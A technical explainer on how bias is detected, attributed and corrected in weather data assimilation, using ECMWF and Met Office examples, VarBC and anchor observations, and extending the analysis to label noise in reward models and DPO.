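(1 − K)²σ² + [K²σ² + (1 − K)²σ²] = [K² + 2(1 − K)²]σ²

This is smallest when 2K − 4(1 − K) = 0, or K = 2/3.

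| Gain K | Bias of the analysis | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | σ | 1.41σ |
| 1/2 | 0.50σ | 0.71σ | 0.87σ |
| 2/3 | 0.33σ | 0.75σ | 0.82σ |
| 1 | 0 | σ | σ |

If the background were unbiased, the best gain would be 1/2 and the total error would be 0.71σ. A forecaster who knows about the bias can reduce its effect by raising the gain to 2/3, but a third of the bias remains in the analysis, which is also noisier than at a gain of 1/2.

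The bias also carries over from one analysis to the next. Suppose the model warms by 0.1° too much between analyses and K is ½. Each analysis halves the bias of the background, and the model then adds another 0.1°. The cycle settles with the background 0.2° too warm and the analysis 0.1° too warm. If observations arrive half as often, the model drifts for twice as long between analyses, and both biases double if K stays the same.

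A change in the observing schedule can therefore look like a change in the climate. In a simulation by Dee with unbiased observations and a drifting model, the mean error of the analysis was 0.21 at one observing frequency and 0.11 at another, so a comparison of the two periods would show a temperature change that had not happened.

### Corrections that keep recurring

The easiest sign of bias to look for is a correction that the assimilation system keeps making. This correction, called the analysis increment, is the analysis minus the background, or K times the innovation. If neither the observations nor the background were biased, the increments would average to zero over time. Dee's 2005 workshop slides, also called *Bias and Data Assimilation*, show mean increments near zero for a system that assimilated simulated observations.

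By contrast, in ERA-40, which used real observations, the mean temperature increments for August 2002 exceeded 1°C in parts of the stratosphere. They alternated between warming and cooling with height, and at a given time of day their geographical pattern roughly matched the positions of the satellites. The model was fairly accurate and observations were plentiful in the middle of the troposphere, the layer below the stratosphere, but even there the mean was a large fraction of a typical single increment.

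The size and shape of these corrections can be misleading, because K affects both. In the drifting-model example, the background is 0.2° too warm but the mean increment is only −0.1°. The assimilation system also spreads each correction to other heights and variables according to assumptions about how background errors are related. McNally tested this in *The assimilation of stratospheric satellite data at ECMWF*, using simulated satellite data and a large, smooth temperature error. The analysis corrected too little near the top of the model and produced oscillations below. The alternating bands in ERA-40 may therefore be partly an artefact of the assimilation rather than a bias that really changes sign with height. A temperature bias can also produce persistent wind increments where nobody has measured the wind.

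Small increments don't prove that bias is absent, either. In a trial run for ERA-40, ECMWF left out the data from one satellite instrument, the Stratospheric Sounding Unit, for three months in early 1995. Dee reports in *Detection and correction of model bias during data assimilation* that the mean temperature increments jumped by about 0.5°C. The jump came from the change in the data, not the atmosphere, because the model had a persistent warm bias in the upper stratosphere, where the missing instrument was the main source of observations.

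### Innovations and the attribution problem

Dee considers innovations more informative than increments for identifying bias, since K has not yet altered them. Averaging the earlier expression gives

mean innovation ≈ observation bias − H ×

For one thermometer, this is simply the difference between the two biases. Very different situations can produce the same value, as these examples with K = ½ show:

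| Observation bias | Background bias | Mean innovation | Bias of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1° | 0 | +1° | +0.5° |
| 0 | −1° | +1° | −0.5° |
| +3° | +2° | +1° | +2.5° |
| +2° | +2° | 0 | +2° |

The first three rows have the same mean innovation, but the analysis is too warm in two of them and too cold in the other. In the last row, the observations and the background agree, but both are wrong. Adding the same amount to both biases never changes the innovation, but it changes the error of the analysis by that amount. Mean increments have the same limitation because they are calculated from the innovations. Dee concludes that no general method can identify the source of a bias from the mean innovation alone. The same difficulty arises when human judgements disagree with a model's scores and there are no trusted labels.

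A change in the mean innovation is easier to interpret than its level. If the innovations for one instrument suddenly shift while those for the others do not, that instrument is probably developing a fault. Dee describes detecting such faults early as a main purpose of monitoring. *Observational bias correction in data assimilation* (Bormann, Hersbach and Dee, 2023) shows a drift in one channel of the European weather satellite Meteosat-9, where ice was building up on the sensor and changing the wavelengths it responded to.

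According to McNally, ECMWF could use this method to detect systematic errors in satellite data as small as a few tenths of a degree. Below some level, however, forecasters can't easily tell whether the error is in the data or in the model they are using as the standard.

### Innovations that are correlated in time

A bias that averages to zero, like that of the thermometer in sun and shade, may not show up in the mean innovation. But if it changes sign between day and night, the innovations will alternate predictably. Forecasters can detect this by testing whether the innovations are correlated in time. In an optimal system they should be uncorrelated, because the system could have used any pattern that helps predict the next innovation to improve the background.

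To find such patterns, analysts split a series of innovations into waves of different periods and plot the strength of each. Uncorrelated innovations give a flat, or white, spectrum. Dee applied this test to innovations from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction for radiosonde temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere. The data covered January and February 2005 and came from up to 327 stations at each height. The spectra showed too much variation at periods longer than 10 days and a strong peak at one day.

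Dee suggests different causes for the daily peak at different heights. Near the ground, the model may have underestimated the temperature difference between day and night. Higher up, the likely cause was sunlight warming the radiosondes. A model error and an instrument error would both recur every 24 hours, so the spectrum alone can't show which one caused the peak.

The test also cannot detect constant biases, because the calculation removes each station's mean before comparing the waves. An unbiased system can fail the test if K is too small. Each analysis then corrects too little of the background's error, some of the remaining error carries over into the next forecast, and successive innovations are correlated.

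### How forecasters found the source

To separate the sources of bias, forecasters need more than the innovations of a single instrument. Dee lists independent observations, knowledge of the underlying causes, and hypotheses about what errors from each source would look like.

A second instrument is sometimes enough to show where a bias comes from. Bormann and colleagues give the example of an infrared channel on the American satellite NOAA-14 that read 2.0°C higher than the background. The same channel on NOAA-16 and other channels sensitive to similar radiation showed no such bias. An error in the background would have affected all of them, so the fault was in the NOAA-14 instrument.

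For AMSU-A, a microwave instrument on the same family of satellites, the evidence suggested that the bias came from the model. The instrument's channel 14 responds mainly to temperatures in the upper stratosphere, where the pressure is about a thousandth of that at the ground. The mean innovations varied seasonally with an amplitude of about 3°C, rising in one hemisphere while falling in the other. A constant calibration error would have shifted the innovations in both hemispheres in the same direction. Forecasters also knew that ECMWF's model had large seasonal temperature errors at these heights.

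This was strong evidence but not proof, because errors in the radiation calculation can also depend on the state of the atmosphere and so vary with the seasons. McNally reports that a comparison with an independent satellite instrument, the Halogen Occultation Experiment, confirmed that the error was in the model. ECMWF later assimilated channel 14 without correcting it, as *ATOVS radiances at ECMWF* describes. The uncorrected channel served as an anchor, limiting how much the model's error could affect the corrections to other channels.

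Forecasters can also trace a bias by leaving out the suspect data. Dee's slides describe an experiment in which ECMWF estimated model errors along with the state of the atmosphere. The estimates contained persistent errors at low levels near major airports, an unlikely place for a model error. When the researchers withheld all aircraft reports from around Denver, the apparent model error there disappeared, so the system had been treating a bias in the observations as an error in the model. The researchers suspected that aircraft were sending their reports slightly late while climbing or descending, which led the system to place the readings at the wrong height.

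### The false jump of 1975–76

An attempt to remove a bias can also introduce one. Haimberger (2005), in *Homogenization of radiosonde temperature time series using ERA-40 analysis feedback information*, compared the ERA-40 background with decades of radiosonde readings to find sudden shifts caused by equipment changes. At a height of about 20 km, the average difference between the two for stations south of 25°N jumped by about 1°C in January 1975, and the jump mostly reversed in September 1976.

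The same shifts appeared in an average over 900 stations worldwide. New equipment at one station would barely change such an average, and hundreds of stations were unlikely to have changed their equipment at once. But all of them shared the ERA-40 background, which satellite data affected almost everywhere. Haimberger traced the shifts to an erroneous bias correction of data from one satellite, NOAA-4.

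Two slower changes in the same curve had other causes. The difference shifted in the late 1980s because the observations changed as Australia and many Pacific islands gradually adopted a new type of radiosonde. During the 1990s it drifted by 0.65°C per decade, mainly because the background warmed. ERA-40 produced too much tropical rain as it assimilated more humidity data, and the condensing water heated the model's atmosphere. Haimberger needed equipment records and knowledge of the model's rainfall problem to tell the two causes apart.

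Haimberger corrected the background before examining individual stations, assuming that its biases were global and that radiosonde biases were local. Subtracting the global average difference, with a smaller correction where radiosondes were plentiful, almost entirely removed the NOAA-4 jump and reduced the drift of the 1990s to 0.09°C per decade. The shift from the new radiosondes remained, as expected if its cause was regional. The assumption would fail if many countries made similar changes at once. In a later paper, *Homogenization of Radiosonde Temperature Time Series Using Innovation Statistics*, Haimberger acknowledged that most of the remaining shifts in the global average were much harder to attribute to either the background or the radiosondes.

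The later paper also used a comparison that doesn't involve the background. Many stations launch radiosondes at both midnight and noon Greenwich time, so Haimberger subtracted one reading from the other and looked for jumps in the difference. Any jump found this way can safely be attributed to the radiosondes. The comparison is good for finding errors from solar heating, which affect only daytime readings, but an error that is the same day and night cancels out.

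### The cost of blaming the wrong source

Suppose a thermometer reads 1° too high, the background is unbiased and K is ½. The mean innovation is then 1° and the analysis is 0.5° too warm. Two different corrections would bring the mean innovation to zero. If the forecaster blames the thermometer and subtracts 1° from its readings, the analysis becomes unbiased. If the forecaster blames the model and adds 1° to the background, both inputs are 1° too warm, so the analysis is too, and its error has doubled.

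A correction can therefore remove all visible disagreement between the model and the observations and still make the analysis worse. This risk also applies to automatic methods such as variational bias correction, which estimates observation biases together with the state of the atmosphere. Dee writes that when the source of a known bias is uncertain, leaving it uncorrected may be the safest option.

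Forecasters can check an attribution by seeing whether the forecasts improve. If the model was biased, correcting the background should give the next forecast a better starting point, and less bias should build up before the next analysis. Dee recommends comparing the estimated background bias with that from a control run without the correction. If the bias is no smaller in the corrected run, the forecaster may have attributed to the model a bias that came from the observations. But the test can also fail when the attribution is right, because some models quickly drift back to a biased state even from an accurate start.

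## How is bias corrected in data assimilation?

To correct a bias during assimilation, forecasters have to attribute it to a source, which they can't do from innovations alone, and then describe it with a formula that has a few adjustable parameters. They also need a reference for estimating those parameters. According to Dee, the references available in practice are independent observations, the background, or the analysis itself. None of these is exactly true, and a bias in the reference can end up in the correction.

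The simplest method is to estimate the bias once and keep subtracting it. ECMWF corrected satellite data this way until 2006, according to a training lecture by Hersbach and Dee (2014), *Bias correction in data assimilation*. Staff typically collected two weeks of innovations for each channel of each instrument, fitted a bias formula to them and stored the result in a file. As satellites multiplied and their biases changed, this became unmanageable. ECMWF replaced it with variational bias correction (VarBC), which re-estimates the biases in every analysis. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction was the first to use VarBC.

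### A formula for the bias

The bias of a satellite channel may depend on the angle at which the instrument views the ground and on the air below it. VarBC therefore writes the bias as a weighted sum:

b(x, β) = β₀ + β₁p₁(x) + β₂p₂(x) + …

Each p is a predictor, a quantity that forecasters can calculate from the model state x or from the instrument's position. The coefficients β (beta) are unknown. A common predictor is the thickness of the layer of air between two pressure levels, which increases as the air warms. Suppose a channel's estimated bias is a constant offset β₀ of 0.5°, plus 0.2° for every 100 metres by which the layer is thicker than usual. Where the layer is 200 metres thicker than usual, the estimated bias is 0.9°.

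A formula like this can represent a selective bias only if someone has chosen a suitable predictor. Too many predictors would overfit the bias, so forecasters use only a few. Eyre (2017), in *The effect of NWP model bias on radiance bias correction schemes*, advises against predictors that the weather model gets badly wrong, such as cloud or land surface temperature.

By 2014, ECMWF was correcting about 1,500 channels from about 40 sensors, with about 11,400 coefficients in total. It also corrected the temperature reports of around 5,000 aircraft. Each aircraft's correction had a constant offset, a term for its rate of ascent and another for its rate of descent.

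### Estimating the state and the bias together

A standard variational analysis minimises the same weighted sum of squares as Bayesian fitting with Gaussian errors, with the background as the centre of the prior. VarBC adds the coefficients β to the unknowns and a third term to this sum, called the cost function:

J(x, β) = (x_b − x)ᵀB_x⁻¹(x_b − x)
 + (β_b − β)ᵀB_β⁻¹(β_b − β)
 + [y − h(x) − b(x, β)]ᵀR⁻¹[y − h(x) − b(x, β)]

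Here x_b is the background and β_b are the coefficients from the previous analysis. B_x, B_β and R are the error covariances of the background, the old coefficients and the observations. The first line penalises changes to the background, the second penalises changes to the coefficients, and the third penalises any misfit that remains after the bias correction.

With one temperature, one reading and a constant bias, the solution is simple. Let d be the innovation after subtracting the old bias estimate. Minimising J gives

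change in x = d × B_x / (B_x + B_β + R)

change in β = d × B_β / (B_x + B_β + R)

If B_x and R are 1, B_β is 0.5 and d is 2.5°, the analysis raises the temperature by 1° and the bias estimate by 0.5°, and leaves the remaining 1° as noise. This split depends entirely on the variances the forecaster specified.

A satellite's thousands of readings share the same few coefficients. Random errors in the readings and in the background largely average out over so many readings, so the coefficients depend mainly on the mean innovation. Other observations of the same air also limit how far the analysis can change x to explain a disagreement.

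The second line of the cost function controls how quickly the coefficients adapt. If B_β is small, changes to the coefficients are penalised heavily, so they move slowly and a sudden instrument fault goes uncorrected for longer. A larger B_β lets them respond faster, but they also follow short-lived errors. The UK's Met Office sets the speed through a "bias halving time", which Eyre gives as two days. With four analyses a day, each analysis would remove about 8% of the remaining error in the coefficients, and three quarters of the original error would be gone after four days.

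VarBC greatly improved the Met Office's forecasts by the standards of the field. Eyre reports that it reduced the error of one-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, which has about half of the atmosphere's mass above it, by 7.1% in the Northern Hemisphere and 5.9% in the Southern.

### The NOAA-9 jumps of 1986

Dee illustrates the method with archived data from the NOAA-9 satellite. The bias in one channel of its Microwave Sounding Unit changed abruptly on 1 November 1986 and again on 4 December, possibly because of solar flares.

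At first, the assimilation system rejected most of the channel's readings. Its quality control discards observations too far from what the background predicts, and the jump had moved most of them outside the limit. Enough readings passed for the next analyses to start adjusting the coefficients. This brought the corrected readings closer to the background, so more of them passed, and the channel gradually returned to use over the next few days.

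The scatter of the innovations stayed the same, which suggests that the instrument's calibration had shifted but its readings were still useful. With a stored correction, someone would have had to notice the jump and calculate a new correction. The case suits VarBC well because a sudden jump in a single channel is unlikely to come from the weather model.

### Correcting the background

If the observations are unbiased and the model is not, the correction should go to the background instead. Dee describes a filter that does this in two steps. Let b̂ be the estimated bias of the background. For a directly observed temperature,

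new b̂ = old b̂ − K_b × [y − (x_b − old b̂)]

analysis = (x_b − new b̂) + K × [y − (x_b − new b̂)]

In the first step, the filter subtracts the old bias estimate from the background and compares the result with the observation. If this corrected background is still too warm on average, the term in brackets is negative and b̂ rises. In the second step, the filter runs an ordinary analysis from the newly corrected background. The gain K_b is usually small, so that b̂ follows the long-term average error rather than the weather.

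In the earlier example of a model that warms by 0.1° too much between analyses, b̂ settles at 0.1° and the analysis, previously 0.1° too warm, becomes unbiased. The model still adds an extra 0.1° to each forecast, but the filter removes it before it can accumulate.

Dee tested the filter in the simulation with a drifting model. After a few analyses to estimate the bias, the mean errors at the two observing frequencies fell from 0.21 and 0.11 to 0.02, so the false change in climate disappeared. The test favoured the filter because the observations were unbiased and the drift was steady. If the observations had been 0.3° too high, b̂ would have settled at a value that made the corrected background 0.3° too high as well.

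A simplified version of the filter needs almost no extra computation. It does the analysis first and then subtracts a small fraction of the analysis increment from b̂. But both versions correct the forecast only after the bias has developed, and Dee would prefer to correct the model's rate of change while the model runs.

### Weak-constraint 4D-Var

Four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var) fits a forecast to observations made at different times within a period called the assimilation window. The standard form treats the model as perfect, so the analysis can change only the state at the start of the window. Suppose the true temperature is steady but the model warms by 0.6° over a 12-hour window. If the observations are evenly spread and the background has little weight, the best-fitting forecast starts 0.3° too cold and ends 0.3° too warm.

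The weak-constraint form also estimates the model's error. In *Model bias in data assimilation*, Trémolet describes an ECMWF version that adds the same correction η (eta) to the forecast at every step of the window. The cost function gains a term ηᵀQ⁻¹η, where Q is the assumed covariance of the model error. In the example, a correction of −0.05° per hour would cancel the drift and let the forecast start from the right temperature.

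Choosing Q is difficult. Trémolet calculated that, at ECMWF's resolution, it would take 9 million years to collect as many observations as Q has parameters. One shortcut is to make Q proportional to B_x, but then η and the correction to the starting state have the same spatial patterns and mostly extract the same information. Trémolet instead ran a set of slightly different forecasts and estimated Q from the differences in their rates of change. The resulting patterns were narrower than those in B_x.

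In a test for July 2004, η captured a systematic temperature error in the winter stratosphere. Over Antarctica, the corrections to the starting state and their oscillations with height became much smaller. But the same system also treated biased aircraft reports near Denver as a model error. Trémolet explains that aircraft around a large airport report throughout the window, so a constant local warming or cooling fits their reports easily. Standard 4D-Var can't fit them as closely, because a change made at the start of the window spreads out as the forecast runs.

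ECMWF later had more success in the stratosphere. *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction* (Francis, Fowler and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons. Model biases there cover larger areas than errors in the starting state, which makes the two easier to separate. The stratosphere also has many radio occultation measurements, which record how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites and have very little bias. Even so, *The importance of the timing of anchor observations* (Fowler, Francis and colleagues, 2025) reports that very few forecasting centres have applied the method successfully. Most centres therefore have to use VarBC with a biased model.

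### Correcting towards a biased model

Suppose an instrument reads 0.5° too high and the background has a bias of m. The mean innovation is 0.5° − m. If VarBC subtracts all of this from the readings as instrument bias, the corrected readings will average the truth plus m.

Suppose an instrument reads 0.5° too high and the model's bias is m. If m is zero, variational bias correction (VarBC) removes the instrument's bias. If m is 0.5°, the instrument and the model agree, so VarBC changes nothing. If m is 1°, VarBC adds 0.5° to readings that were already too high. In every case, the corrected readings have the same bias as the model, so they can no longer pull the analysis away from that bias.

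Anchor observations, which forecasters trust to be unbiased and leave uncorrected, limit this effect. They are like trusted labels that can serve as a reference for other human judgements. Eyre (2016), in *Observation bias correction schemes in data assimilation systems*, studied the problem with a single variable, and the later slides give the resulting formulas.

Let the analysis be a weighted average of the background, the anchors and the corrected observations, with weights w_b, w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. Let f be the bias of the background and a the bias of the analysis. The anchors have no bias. VarBC adjusts the other observations until they agree on average with the analysis, so their bias is also a. Then

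a = w_b f + w₂a

and, because 1 − w₂ = w_b + w₁,

a = f × w_b / (w_b + w₁)

Between analyses, the forecast drifts back towards the model's own preferred state, which has a bias of m. If it covers a fraction α of the distance each time, then f = (1 − α)a + αm. Writing γ for α/(1 − α) and solving the two equations gives

a/m = γw_b / [γ(w_b + w₁) + w₁]

f/m = γ(w_b + w₁) / [γ(w_b + w₁) + w₁]

To imitate the Met Office's global system, Eyre set w₁ and w₂ each to 0.2 and γ to 0.1, which corresponds to a model that returns to its preferred state over about three days. The second row of the table shows this case. The other rows divide the same total observation weight, 0.4, differently.

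| Weight of anchors | Weight of corrected observations | Background bias ÷ model bias | Analysis bias ÷ model bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Without anchors, the analysis has the model's full bias, however many observations the system assimilates. In the Met Office case, between a fifth and a third of the bias remains, more than Eyre had expected. Correcting the observations against the background instead of the analysis leaves slightly more bias, with ratios of 0.33 and 0.27.

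Eyre concludes that bias correction is not "passive", because correcting a larger share of the observations draws the analysis towards the model. In the equation, a depends only on the ratio of w_b to w₁, so the corrected observations can affect the average only by changing that ratio. New satellite data do not increase the bias if the ratio stays the same, but they do if they reduce the weight of the anchors and not that of the background, for example because the forecaster now considers the background more precise.

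A single variable can't show where the anchors should be, and the real ratio will vary with height, region and quantity. Eyre's figure of about 0.3 is therefore best read as a rough average for the whole system.

### Which anchors help

Francis and colleagues extended the theory to many variables and included random errors. They calculated how much of the background's bias reaches the coefficients β in the first analysis, starting from correct coefficients. When anchors and corrected observations measure the same single quantity, the error in β is proportional to

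R₂ / (B_x + R₂)

multiplied by the bias of the background, where R₂ is the error variance of the anchor. If the anchor is as noisy as the background, this factor is 0.5. It falls to 0.2 if the anchor's variance is a quarter of the background's, and rises to 0.8 if it is four times as large. Only an anchor with no random error would reduce it to zero. Noise in the anchors therefore lets bias into the correction, even though the noise itself averages to zero. Having more anchors helps in the same way as having more precise ones.

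The researchers tested this with Lorenz 96, a simple chaotic system that meteorologists use to try out assimilation methods. It has 40 variables arranged in a ring, which imitate a quantity carried around a circle of latitude. Variable k changes at the rate

dx_k/dt = x_{k−1}(x_{k+1} − x_{k−2}) − x_k + F

where F is a constant forcing, set to 8 for the true system. The observations to be corrected were 2 units too high, with random errors of standard deviation 1. The anchors had only random errors.

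In the first experiment, both kinds of observation covered all 40 variables and the background was 0.15 too high everywhere. Francis and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the anchors' noise from 0.1 to 10 and repeated the analysis 3,000 times with different random errors. As the anchors became noisier, the average error in the estimated bias grew relative to its random scatter, and the results followed the theoretical curve.

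In the second experiment, anchors measured the odd-numbered variables and biased instruments measured the even-numbered ones. Information could pass between the two sets only through B_x, which specifies how strongly errors in neighbouring variables are related. The researchers added a background bias of 0.3 in different places and varied the distance over which errors were correlated in B_x.

| Where the background was biased | Effect of assuming longer correlations |
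|---|---|
| Only at the anchors | Error in the bias estimate grew |
| Only at the biased instruments | Error remained significant throughout |
| At both | Error shrank |

Anchors thus help when B_x links their locations to those of the corrected observations and the model has a similar bias in both places. If the model is biased only at the anchors, the same link spreads a correction to places that don't need it. For example, radiosondes are mostly launched over land, so if the model is too warm over land but not over the sea, radiosondes could introduce an error into the correction of satellite data over the sea.

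In the third experiment, the researchers biased the forecast model by setting its forcing to 8.8 instead of 8, then ran 200 analyses in sequence. The bias of the estimated state levelled off after about 20 analyses, at about a tenth of its random scatter. The bias of the coefficient levelled off after about 90, at about 0.12 of its scatter. These biases are small, but the conditions were favourable, with an anchor at every variable and a weak model bias. The slow growth matters more for real systems, because a trial of a few days could miss it.

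In the real atmosphere, radiosondes and radio occultation provide good coverage of temperature, but there are fewer anchors for wind and humidity. Francis and colleagues single out humidity in the upper troposphere, where models have known biases and only a few radiosondes can check them. Radio occultation measurements have been plentiful only since 2006, so reanalyses of earlier years depend more on radiosondes. The anchors may also be biased. Forecasters correct radiosondes for solar heating before using them, and leave some satellite channels uncorrected only because they believe the model's bias is much larger than the channel's.

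### When anchors report

In 4D-Var, the model's bias grows during the assimilation window, so the timing of the anchors matters too. Fowler and colleagues compared three arrangements of anchors in Lorenz 96, using a strongly biased model, with a forcing of 12 instead of 8, and instruments that read 0.5 too high.

The bias estimates were best when the anchors came at the end of the window and the biased instruments halfway through. They were worst when the order was reversed, because the model keeps drifting after the last anchor and VarBC attributes the extra drift to the instruments that report at the end. When the anchors were noisier than the instruments, the average error in the estimated bias fell below −0.5 by the third analysis. The average estimate had therefore changed sign, so the average correction moved the readings further from the truth. More precise anchors reduced this build-up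 of error.

Late anchors can bias the estimate of the starting state, because a model that drifts upwards can match a precise reading at the end of the window only by starting too low. The best timing for estimating the bias coefficients is therefore not always the best for estimating the state. In a sequence of ten analyses with noisy anchors, however, the arrangement with the worst bias estimates also produced the most biased state.

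The same study found that a standard measure of an observation's value can underestimate the value of anchors. Forecasting centres often estimate how much each type of observation reduced the error of a particular forecast, because this takes much less computation than rerunning the system without that type. By this measure, the corrected observations sometimes appeared more valuable than the anchors. But when Fowler and colleagues removed half of each type in turn, removing anchors always increased the forecast error more. The standard measure doesn't include the anchors' cumulative effect on the corrections of all the other data.

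Judging the forecasts against later analyses instead of the truth also made the loss look smaller. Forecasts and analyses from the same system can share a bias, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The Met Office's 7.1% improvement was also measured against analyses, so it doesn't show whether VarBC introduced a shared bias.

### Learned corrections and inherited bias

The corrections described so far use formulas chosen in advance, but the pattern of the errors can also be learned from past analyses. Dee sketched an early version of this approach, which predicts the next analysis increment from the previous ones and corrects the background before the observations arrive. In a simulation, the model's error combined a slowly changing bias, a roughly daily cycle and correlated noise. A statistical model predicted each increment from the last six and kept updating its coefficients,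 which reduced the typical analysis error from 0.52 to 0.23.

This method can correct errors that a constant b̂ would miss, such as a bias that changes sign between day and night. It is valid only if the predictable part of the increments comes from model error. If sunlight warms the radiosondes every afternoon, the increments will contain a regular afternoon warming, and the learned correction will add it to the forecast. A neural network trained on the same increments would have the same problem, and because it is more flexible, it could also reproduce more complicated observation biases.

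Bias can also pass into weather models that learn the whole forecast from data. Developers commonly train these models on reanalyses, which are long records of past weather such as ERA-40, to predict each analysis from the previous one. If the analyses of some region are always 0.3° too warm, the forecast with the lowest training error is also 0.3° too warm.

The effect of a bias that changes over time is harder to predict. The faulty correction of NOAA-4 data affected ERA-40 for less than two years, so a network trained on the full record might learn little of it. A bias that lasted for decades would have a much larger effect. Testing the network on later analyses with the same bias would not reveal the problem, but comparing its output with anchor observations could reveal it where they exist.

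## Does a reward model average out noise and absorb bias?

Just as a weather model picks up the bias of the analyses it learns from, a reward model will pick up any habit that most raters share, whether or not it reflects good judgement. Random mistakes do less damage, but they don't cancel out completely. A thermometer can read too high or too low, so its random errors can offset each other, but when a rater chooses between two answers and the correct choice is "A", every mistake is a "B".

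### Random flips

Suppose raters prefer response A to response B with probability p, which follows from the true scores by the Bradley–Terry rule. Some choices will go to the lower-scoring response even if nobody makes a mistake. At p = 0.8 this happens one time in five, and the fit uses that proportion to work out how far apart the scores are. A flip is an additional mistake, such as clicking the wrong button. Let ε now stand for the share of choices that random mistakes reverse. The record shows A if a rater preferred A and made no mistake, or preferred B and made one, so

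recorded probability of A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the recorded probability is 0.68. The learned difference in scores is the log-odds of the recorded probability, so it falls from 1.39 to 0.75. More data will make this estimate more precise but won't bring it back to 1.39. Noise in the inputs to a regression flattens the fitted line in much the same way.

The order of the two responses survives. Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

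recorded probability − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

so if ε is below one half, the response that most raters prefer still wins most of the recorded choices.

| True difference in scores | Learned difference, 20% flipped | Learned difference, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.39 |

Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the preference labels multiplies small reward differences by about 1 − 2ε. Large differences shrink proportionally more, because the recorded probability that the better response wins can't exceed 1 − ε. At a flip rate of 20%, even a perfect response loses a fifth of its comparisons with a terrible one, which limits the learned reward difference to 1.39.

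This uneven shrinkage can change the order of responses that raters did not compare directly. Suppose A is truly 4 points better than C, and B is 3.8 points better. Raters compare A with C directly, but they compare B with C only through D, a response halfway between the two. At a flip rate of 20%, A's lead over C shrinks to 1.32. B's lead consists of two steps of 1.9, and each shrinks to 0.954, for a total of 1.91. A fit to these comparisons would rank B above A.

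If each pair of responses has only one label, mistakes can average out only across pairs. This can happen because the reward model fits all the pairs with the same parameters. Liu and colleagues show that when the score is a weighted sum of features, training a reward model is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Opposite mistakes on pairs with similar features then largely cancel. This works well only when there are many more labels than weights to estimate. The language model LLaMA 7B, for example, supplies 4,096 features, so 10,000 comparisons would provide fewer than three labels per weight. A pretrained model probably needs far fewer features to predict preferences, but a model flexible enough to fit every pair separately would learn the mistakes too.

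Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, calculated how much extra data flips require. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For a method that corrects for the flips, the error in the parameters is at most proportional to

[1 / (1 − 2ε)] × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Matching the accuracy of clean labels therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

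The flip rate in real data is uncertain. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers and about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers. If every comparison had a clear right answer and labellers made mistakes independently at rate ε, two of them would agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², and 72.6% agreement would imply a flip rate of about 16%. Near-ties also cause disagreement, so the true rate of random mistakes is probably lower. The calculation misses mistakes that labellers share, because those cause no disagreement.

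### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows ε can undo the shrinkage. For a single pair, rearranging the equation gives

p = (recorded probability − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

which turns 0.68 back into 0.8. But a reward model rarely sees the same pair many times, so the correction has to go into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For a reward model, the loss on one comparison is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived a corrected loss for classifiers, which sort examples into two classes. If mistakes are equally common in both directions, it is

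corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, this is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded choice minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite one.

To check that it works, write L for the loss on the correct choice and L′ for the loss on the wrong one. The record is correct with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, so the expected corrected loss is

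{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L − εL′] + ε[(1 − ε)L′ − εL]} / (1 − 2ε)

The terms in L′ cancel. The coefficients of L add up to (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε, so the result is L. On average, the corrected loss on noisy labels therefore equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels wrong, the methods of Natarajan and colleagues still classified over 88% of examples correctly.

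Chowdhury and colleagues applied the same correction to DPO and to reward models, and tested both on film reviews. They had the language model GPT-2 Large write four continuations of the first 20 tokens (short pieces of text) of each real review. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for more positive reviews. For training, they used 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in reward and flipped 40% of the labels at random. They then used the reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the average true reward of the reviews that the trained policies wrote.

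| Labels and loss | Reward model and PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 40% flipped, smoothed loss | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The correction recovered most of the loss in one case and all of it in the other. By the sample-size formula, 10,000 comparisons with 40% flipped are about as informative as 400 clean ones, so the task must have been easy to learn. The reward of 0.78 had a standard deviation of 0.41, about what one would expect if 78% of the reviews scored near 1 and the rest near 0. The flips seem to have made some reviews negative rather than making all of them slightly less positive.

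The smoothed loss in the table is a common alternative that adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice + ε × loss for the opposite choice

With unlimited data, this has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time. In the example, the recorded probability of 0.68 becomes 0.61 and the learned difference falls from 0.75 to 0.44, further from the true 1.39. Smoothing can still help with limited data because it discourages overconfident predictions. This may be why it improved results with PPO but not with DPO.

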